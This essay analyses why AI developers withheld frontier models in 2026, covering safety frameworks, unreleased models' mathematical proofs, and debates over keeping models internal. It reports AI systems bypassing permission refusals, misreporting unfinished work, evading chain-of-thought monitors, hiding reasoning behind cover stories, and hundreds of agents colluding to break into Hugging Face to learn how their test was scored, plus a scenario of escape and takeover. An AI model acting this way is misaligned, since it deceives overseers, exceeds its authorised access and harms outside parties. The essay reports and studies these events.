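Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding "laziness". An AI agent often runs into obstacles, such as a missing file or a program that crashes, and it isn't much use if it gives up at the first one. But a refusal of permission is also an obstacle, and a model trained to get past obstacles may try to get past that too. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but it also seems to have been less careful.

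OpenAI made this decision because of how GPT-6.1 Astra tended to behave. The capability thresholds do not explain it, because they measure what a model is able to do, and OpenAI had already released a model at the highest cyber level. The framework treats misbehaviour by the model as a danger and lists reliable instruction-following as one way to show that a model is safe, but it does not say what standard a model must meet. Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar" without defining it, so outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the published policy. Anthropic's published policy also gave them no way to predict its decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release.

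OpenAI's framework promises test results for "major deployments", which doesn't cover a model that OpenAI never deploys. Researchers who wanted to assess the decision had little more than Jain's statement. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected several responses the next day. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the decision great news, but pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. He wanted independent oversight of such decisions, and warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed would not necessarily fix the underlying problem.

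Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the available information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. He was also concerned about groups of agents, because his research shows that testing each agent alone cannot always predict how the group will behave. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield considered the decision one small step and wanted governments, rather than AI companies, to set enforceable rules.

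They complained that they had to trust OpenAI's account of why it had not released the model, but none of them argued that it should have.

The decision also came at a sensitive time. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* notes that OpenAI had paused training the week before and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Publicity alone seems an unlikely explanation for withholding the model. Although it could have helped OpenAI look responsible, it also meant giving up a product planned for the following month while competing closely with Anthropic.

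### What happened to it afterwards

GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public under that name. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving its predecessor. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October at the earliest, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer for an improved Astra. At a rate of 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, seven weeks equals about two points of progress. Customers could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. OpenAI shelved only the strongest model of that generation, and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol still went on sale.

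OpenAI reportedly still intended to use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model to train successors. This would make sense, because pretraining is expensive and, as OpenAI found with GPT-4, can provide most of a model's ability. A developer can discard the later training that produced unwanted behavior and keep the base model. If the report is right, OpenAI withheld the model from customers but continued to benefit from it.

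It is also unclear how much OpenAI improved the behaviour that had stopped the release. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Inaccurate reporting was one of the two faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

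Leaving out an obstacle may be a milder fault than implying that unfinished work is done. GPT-6.2 Astra may also have been much better than the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in both respects. But unless OpenAI publishes comparable results for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the old standard or OpenAI relaxed it. The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

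### Rules that their author can change

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. A model meets this threshold when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The threshold specifically requires tighter security, so OpenAI can use such a model widely for its own research.

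The Critical level of self-improvement is much closer to AGI. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Under the framework, OpenAI must again halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards. If OpenAI applied this rule literally, work on an AGI-level system could stop before anyone had to decide whether to release it. In August, however, OpenAI kept working on parts of Astra while it wrote the new requirements, and it might do the same here.

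The standard for adequate safeguards is also loose. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase that sets no maximum level of risk and no specific test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (ailabwatch, 2025) argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not say how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work.

OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The exception exists because OpenAI's safeguards can do less to reduce the total danger once another company is selling the same ability without them.

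Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for this condition is that if a careful company stops while others continue, the less careful ones move ahead, and the world may be no safer.

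Each company can make the same argument about the others. A pledge with this exception is weakest when the race is close, which is also when companies are most tempted to skimp on safety. It would have the most force for a developer that was far ahead, which could keep an AGI-level system internal for a long time with little risk of being overtaken. A developer with a rival a few weeks behind would have a reason to proceed.

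Companies can still be cautious without a binding rule. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, soon after it dropped the pledge, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although no published threshold required it. Flexible rules also let OpenAI respond within weeks to dangers it had not anticipated in 2025. But this caution depends on who runs the company and how much pressure they are under, which forecasters cannot learn from a policy.

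The law requires only some of OpenAI's safety practices. OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European requirements. When OpenAI (2026) introduced it in May, the company noted that the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI can change those practices through its ordinary procedure, in which the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides. The chief executive therefore has to follow the rules but can also approve changes to them, unless the board overrules the decision.

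By November, OpenAI had added a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI says these reviews slow its releases. But it says only that the resulting decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the company can decide when to consult this internal panel.

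## Unreleased models known only by their results

Developers sometimes publish the output of an unreleased model, often a mathematical proof. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the system that wrote it, so these results are some of the best public evidence of what unreleased systems can do. A correct proof shows that the system could produce it at least once, under conditions the developer may not describe.

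### An Olympiad score with a warning about release

On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. OpenAI gave its model the same time limits and no internet access or other tools. The model solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42.

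Three former Olympiad medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI and had to agree on every score. The contest's own markers did not take part, and one point less than the model's score of 35 would have meant silver instead of gold. But OpenAI posted the proofs publicly, and nobody has seriously disputed that they are correct. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score, graded by the official markers, for a version of its Gemini model.

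Wei was unusually direct about access. He said GPT-5 was coming soon, but the Olympiad model was a research experiment, and OpenAI did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Readers of the announcement knew OpenAI already had a model better at mathematics than its new flagship.

Other companies released models with comparable ability in stages. On 1 August Google gave its highest-paying subscribers a faster version of its Olympiad model, but this version reached only the bronze standard in Google's own tests. On 27 November the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which it said had solved five of the six problems. That was 131 days after Wei's announcement, though by then the problems and their solutions had been public for four months. OpenAI does not appear to have identified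 any later product as its Olympiad model, so it is unclear when, or whether, that model was released.

Models already on sale may also have been closer to this result than the announcement suggested. Within days, the researchers Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve five of the problems, two of them with short hints, if a program made it repeatedly check and correct its proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that weekend that such scores depend heavily on the conditions. For example, a team that works in parallel and submits only its best answer will do better than any one member alone. OpenAI had kept to the contest's time limit but did not publish how much computation it had used.

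### 722 manuscripts and too few readers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

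The manuscripts therefore differ in how well they have been verified. A result with a complete Lean proof is very probably true if the formal statement matches the English one. The other results remain claims until specialists have read them. The collection includes a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, another famous unsolved problem, for a special class of geometric objects. The Next Web adds that not every result came from OpenAI's standard procedure, so a description of that procedure may not explain the most striking ones.

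In late November, Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* still predicted that the October results would take some time to confirm. If a specialist needed a week for each manuscript, reading them all would take about 14 years of work. A developer with a good enough model can publish mathematics much faster than others can check it, unless the developer also supplies formal proofs.

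Checking the logic also does not establish that a result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI staff said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, corrected the claim, which had made a literature search sound like discovery. "Open" on his site meant that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found real solutions in existing papers that he had missed.

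It can be just as hard to establish how much people contributed. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that the model behind the October manuscripts had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the standard equations for moving fluids can break down. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning which method he and his colleague Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this. Choosing a promising method is a large part of solving a hard problem, so if people chose this one, the result is weaker evidence of what the model can do by itself. Readers cannot tell from the finished proof who chose the method, because the proof would look the same either way.

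### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s* for which the sum has no finite value. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. If Riemann was right, the number of primes below *x* differs from a standard estimate by at most about √*x* times the logarithm of *x*, a very small error when *x* is large.

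International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that the note did not say which version of Claude he had used. Mills, whose article draws on people familiar with the companies' internal debates, describes it as an unreleased "research" version. That fits Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published on 10 August 2026, which reported that an unreleased research Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a longstanding result about what share of the zeros satisfy it.

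Alpöge says he started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proved a counterpart of the Riemann Hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov relied on a form of differentiation that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He also admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

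He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. A machine-written draft in ordinary mathematical prose had run to more than 250,000 pages, and he considered it unreadable.

The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

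- Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, so he had not proved something easier with the same name.
- Several independent checking programs accepted the exported proof. Two of these programs come with their own formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

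unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026, in Chinese) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This check matters because someone could "prove" a theorem in Lean by adding a convenient assumption. The verified results include the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every function mathematicians would like it to cover.

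Using Lean to check Claude's work is not circular, because Claude is a statistical system that can make plausible mistakes, while Lean's core is a small program that tests each step against fixed logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of this core in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The complete formal proof and the independent checks are enough to call the Riemann hypothesis proved.

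On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved, mostly because its rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said the announcement was of "historic significance" but expected real understanding to take a long time.

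The Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University accepted that the proof was very likely right but said he did not understand it yet. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal, who called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have prepared a readable account first. Until mathematicians understand the argument, they cannot say how much of it is new and how much is a very long combination of known methods. This affects what outsiders can infer about Claude as well as what they can learn about primes.

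### What a correct proof leaves unknown

Most of these announcements omit the number of problems the model tried. If each of the 722 manuscripts counts as one success, the same collection could come from a model that solved 72% of 1,000 problems or one that solved less than 1% of 100,000. Repeated attempts at a single problem can also hide a low success rate. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one proof. The developer only has to show the successful attempt, and where Lean can reject the failures automatically, staff do not have to read them.

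Anthropic's August report is a partial exception, since it disclosed a failure on the main problem. It also makes the November result harder to interpret. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis in an attempt announced on 10 August, and Alpöge dates the proof of the generalised version to 16 November, 14 weeks later. Anthropic may have built a much better model in between, but for the later proof Claude also had an expert guiding it, new ideas to work from and possibly far more computing power. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the timeline in Alpöge's note, which begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so the published output of one company's unreleased model may have helped a competitor.

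Alpöge himself is an important part of the explanation. In July he had used Claude Fable 5, which customers could also use, to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra. Several independent mathematicians verified that result, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. An expert with a released model could already produce major mathematics, and it would be a mistake to attribute everything that happened in November to a hidden advance. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a report reposted as Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

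The cost is also unknown. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that Anthropic's computing power was central to the achievement, and notes that Alpöge did not disclose how much he used. The size of the code allows a very rough estimate of part of the cost. The files contain about 239 million bytes, or perhaps 60 million tokens at four characters each. If Claude wrote all of that once, at Anthropic's Mythos Preview price of $125 per million output tokens, the final text alone would cost about $7,500, which many university departments could afford. But the search for the argument, the failed attempts and the 250,000-page draft might have cost hundreds or thousands of times more, in which case few people outside a frontier developer could have done the same even with access to the model.

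Developers also control when the public finds out. Alpöge said he made the discovery late on Sunday 15 November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading. He said he messaged its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about his "ability to announce". He wrote that "there was a constraint to respect", and published the day after the stock-market debut. He called the timing "horrible" and rejected any cynical reading of it, but did not explain the delay. Companies about to list their shares face legal limits on what they may say, which could fully explain the delay.

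Even those few days mattered to forecasters, who spent most of that week trying to predict an event that had already happened. Just before the announcement, forecasts on the site Metaculus still pointed to a solution in 2035, and as recently as July they had pointed to the 2040s, though Mowshowitz cautions that some were probably out of date. He also describes a test in which someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days. Claude answered 0.05% and did not consider that the question might itself be a clue.

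The largest uncertainty is how far the ability extends beyond mathematics. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods should work for anything a developer can definitely test, including improvements to AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* takes that possibility seriously but also considers that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

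Both views are consistent with the proof. Lean can check a model's proof quickly and reliably, which makes training and repeated attempts unusually effective. Parts of AI research can be checked in a similar way, such as making a program run faster, so Yudkowsky's worry is reasonable there. Most cognitive work, such as choosing a legal strategy or deciding whom to hire, can't be. If AGI means matching skilled humans across most cognitive work, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence about one part of that work and weak evidence about the rest.

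### A disclosure nobody planned

An accident can reveal things a developer would not choose to advertise. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face was the first to know of the intrusion and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents were probably responsible.

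Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but readers could not yet connect it to an unreleased OpenAI system. OpenAI made that connection a week after the attack, and until then had not known what its agents had done. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed reports. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that agents which should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents' main aim seemed to be to find out how the test they were taking was scored.

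Outsiders could not have learned from a list of solved problems that the agents would cooperate in this way or ignore the limits of their task. But the evidence from the break-in is selective too. METR needed OpenAI's records to reconstruct what the agents had done, and the public heard about the break-in early because the victim was another company with its own reasons to report it. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's internal systems, there would have been no outside victim to report it.

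## Whether to keep the strongest models internal: the debate of November 2026

In November 2026, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models to the public. Axios reported the debate on 24 November. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed common limits on how capable new models may become, and on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced several delays at his company. Some of these measures slow the development of new models and others hold back finished ones. Press reports often failed to distinguish the two, although they affect the public differently.

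### What employees told Axios

More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios anonymously that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). They said the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

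Mills traces the trouble partly to reinforcement learning. A more capable model is better at finding ways to earn its reward without doing what its trainers wanted, and it may bypass a safety restriction if that raises its score. Monitoring is also getting harder, because the most advanced internal models reportedly sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy whoever is checking it. This part of the account is easy to believe because OpenAI has published related findings about two released models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

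Some people wanted AI companies to deploy future frontier models only internally. Others questioned whether the companies should train new models at all, while some insiders thought researchers could fix the control problem. Mills also describes a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal and outsiders benefit through products for enterprise work, science, mathematics and other fields. Customers might then learn little about the model behind a product, just as some people used GPT-4 in Bing without knowing it.

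OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. In the replies Axios quoted, neither company disputed that the companies had much stronger models than those available to the public.

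Outsiders can't check much of the rest. The article doesn't identify the models, describe the tests or give the number of sources at each company, and some sources worked at neither. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the research staff or most of it. Worried people also have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. The headline's phrase "too powerful to ever release" goes further than the article itself.

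There is better evidence for fast internal progress. Anthropic had invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. At that pace, a release lag of the same length would hide about twice as much progress on such tasks as it would have a year earlier. This makes a large gap between internal and public models more plausible, but it does not show whether the companies can control those models.

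The article also doesn't establish that either company has AGI. Mills writes that the internal models have not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, but a model could fall short of that and still count as AGI under the much lower standard of matching skilled humans across most cognitive work.

The companies kept releasing models during this debate. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, a week before the article. Employees may have lost the argument over those models, or may have been worried about stronger ones.

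### Four separate delays at Anthropic

Dario Amodei had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. His second essay added proposals for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. But he thinks companies now need to slow down enough to build it safely. He also wants Anthropic to set an example, because he has seen other companies copy its safety practices when job candidates said those practices had attracted them.

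Anthropic's delays apply to different stages of a model's life:

| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research |
| General release of some new frontier models | Until it improves its misuse classifiers | Sale of existing models |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | While it tested the model further and strengthened its controls | Limited internal use |
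| Use of new frontier models to make later ones more capable | 14 days after training ends, as a trial | Security and safety research |

Only the pause on general release directly affects what customers can buy now. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". But Johnson's opening treats this pause and the six-week delay as one, as though Anthropic planned to release a finished model six weeks late. Nolan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, has a similar problem, although Nolan reports in the article that the company pushed back training.

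The model whose pretraining Anthropic delayed did not exist yet, so it can't be one of the models that worried the people who spoke to Axios. Customers also have no particular reason to expect a new model six weeks after some earlier date. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes between the measures and notes that Anthropic had continued to update Mythos and Fable in recent months.

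It is unclear how the release pause fits with the announcement of Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Amodei called the pause recent, so Anthropic may have started it after that date, or it may have applied only to stronger models. An outsider waiting for the next release would need to know which models Anthropic was holding back and what its classifiers still had to achieve.

Critics doubted that the pretraining delay meant much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay on a personal blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start in January. It also notes that Anthropic disclosed the delay in its stock-market prospectus of 26 October, where it said it had recently chosen to put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft.

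The prospectus makes the delay more credible, since a company can face legal trouble for a false statement to investors. It also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before publishing the essay. But the critic is right that outsiders cannot confirm the dates, and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

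Some of those preparations take a lot of work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and was writing replacements for software it had bought from others. It had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring work, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Rumours spread that weekend that Anthropic had found a way for AI to defeat encryption, but Nolan notes that the company had not confirmed them and that some experts thought they were overblown.

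Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used a forecasting model to estimate the effect on dangerous AI capabilities. The median delay was only two or three days, which he thought was slightly too low.

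Both could be right, because a competitor might gain several weeks on Anthropic while the date at which somebody builds a dangerous system barely changes. Anthropic's researchers can also keep improving their methods until January and use the improvements in the delayed run. In notes to the essay, Amodei accepted that this would make up for only part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

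The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept applying it to every model that advances the frontier, because the delays would accumulate from one generation to the next. Lifland estimates it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These are medians of very wide distributions, and they assume the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress.

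The rule is also hard to enforce from outside. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research is for safety and which is for capabilities. The two often overlap. For example, a better way to detect errors in a model's reasoning helps people monitor the model but can also help train a more capable one.

### Limits on development instead of release

Amodei wants legislation because he doesn't think voluntary measures by a few companies are enough. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees), a limit on how quickly models can help build their successors, and safety standards that get stricter as a model's abilities grow.

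This proposal would cover more of what happens inside the company than most earlier release rules. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training or internally deploying a new frontier model. The government could block training, internal deployment or public release if the model posed an unacceptable risk. In June, by contrast, Anthropic's American researchers could keep using Fable 5 after the US government had cut off customers' access.

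Amodei's limit on self-improvement is a longer version of the wait that Anthropic is trying. It would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the period. Amodei says AI cannot yet build its own successors without human intervention and understanding, but may soon be able to. The wait would give researchers time to study a model before it influenced the next one.

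Lifland estimates that if companies adopted this longer wait in January 2027 and applied it to every improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that could do nearly all white-collar work, the closest of his milestones to AGI, by about three and a half to five months. A law that exempted small improvements would have less effect, since a company could make many small changes without triggering the wait.

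He supports the proposal but considers it far too weak. In his view, researchers need many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, longer than the United States' lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. Amodei expects a pause to fail and to help authoritarian states. Much of their disagreement is about how soon researchers could make such systems safe, which neither can settle from the models of 2026.

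Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that companies would satisfy the rules only on paper. He says embedded evaluators have so far received less than full employee-like access because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. This matters most for internal models, since customers cannot independently check what the evaluators were shown.

In a blog post on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different way to slow down. Developers would agree on common limits for their models and promise not to cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027 and fears that safety work will not keep up, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, a Reuters story in The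 Standard.

His main yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Lower perplexity is better, with a perfect predictor scoring 1 and a model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four scoring 4. The measure is useful for a long-term agreement because it keeps working after models have reached the top of ordinary benchmarks.

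Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) says OpenAI published scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. Ordinary perplexity can't fall below 1, so if the site copied these figures correctly, they must use another scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. The companies would need to agree on a scale and a set of test documents, and keep those documents out of their training data.

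A more serious difficulty is that a model can become more capable without getting better at predicting text. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning techniques can have this effect. Reinforcement learning can too, and it is one of the methods that most worried the people who spoke to Axios. His proposal does include "other measurements", but it would have to rely heavily on them.

Pachocki did not name a first limit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the proposal. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Neither statement committed OpenAI to stop at a particular point.

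An effective limit on development could keep the gap between a company's internal and public models from growing. If the company had to stop development at a certain level of capability, its public models could catch up while researchers improved the safeguards. Withholding finished models while training better ones would widen the gap.

### Reasons to keep a model inside

The most obvious reason to withhold a model is to prevent misuse. Even if only one customer in a million wants to attack a hospital or make a biological weapon, a product with hundreds of millions of users has hundreds of such customers. A company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than that many users. It can also give defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

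*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, mostly argues for release but accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It also considers always keeping public models well behind internal ones, so that defenders have a permanent advantage. This would cost companies a lot of money and require discipline. If they later released a much stronger model all at once, society might be less prepared than if it had seen gradual improvements.

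The case for keeping a model internal also depends on the kind of misuse. The essay suggests that biological attacks may be harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but that refusing dangerous requests hinders defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity, where defenders often need the same abilities as attackers. This gives a company more reason to offer a strong cyber model to selected defenders, and less reason to withhold a strong biology model from everyone if its refusals work.

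Theft of the weights is a weaker reason to keep a model from customers. People who use a model over the internet do not receive its weights, and a thief can steal the weights even if the company has no customers. Limiting release might still help, since the company could run the model on fewer machines and guard those better. Anthropic has begun to require highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. If those clusters have little capacity, the company might not be able to serve many customers, even after it considers a model safe to sell.

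Releasing a model also lets competitors train on its answers, which is called distillation, and use it for their own research. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes these together as plausibly the biggest disadvantage of release. Both could bring dangerous AI sooner and shrink the leading company's advantage.

A company might want to protect that advantage for selfish reasons, but a careful one could also use the extra time for safety work. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying in October that by holding Mythos back from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Although internal use can help a company stay ahead, a company that delays a product can also lose customers, revenue and experience with how people use it.

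The need for revenue limits how far Anthropic and OpenAI could go in keeping their strongest models internal. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of Amodei's essay, so investors do not seem to have minded the delay to pretraining. This is weak evidence that they would accept a permanent ban on releasing the best models. Anthropic was still selling its current ones, and Tech Trenches notes that an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which would have forced some funds to buy the shares.

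Safe Superintelligence started in 2024 with a plan to avoid commercial pressure by selling nothing until it had built safe superintelligence. By November 2025, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever had moved away from the strictest version of this plan. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on deploying AI gradually and in advance, although he still saw advantages in staying out of the commercial race. He argued that people made aircraft and Linux safer by using them, finding the failures and fixing them. The original plan is therefore a poor guide to what the company would do with an AGI-level system, which it might release in stages or show to selected people long before it reached superintelligence.

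### Why keeping it inside may not be safer

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a model can be dangerous before customers get it, although people who favor keeping models internal often assume otherwise. If a company lets an internal model automate its AI research, and the model has goals that nobody intended, it could build a more capable successor with similar goals. If that successor were able to take control from people, a safety test before its public release would probably come too late.

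The company might plan to withhold such a system until it was truly safe, but the essay gives several reasons this could fail. The system might behave well in tests in order to pass them. It could outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it, or escape from the company's computers. Somebody could steal the weights and release them. Even without any of this, the system would be so useful that competition with other companies or countries might push its owner to deploy it.

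The AI Futures Project presented this argument as a story in *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid AI progress. A system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a superintelligent successor whose goals people did not choose. Company and government leaders come to rely on the successor's advice while the public still uses models that are months behind. The scenario explains the argument well but is not evidence that this will happen.

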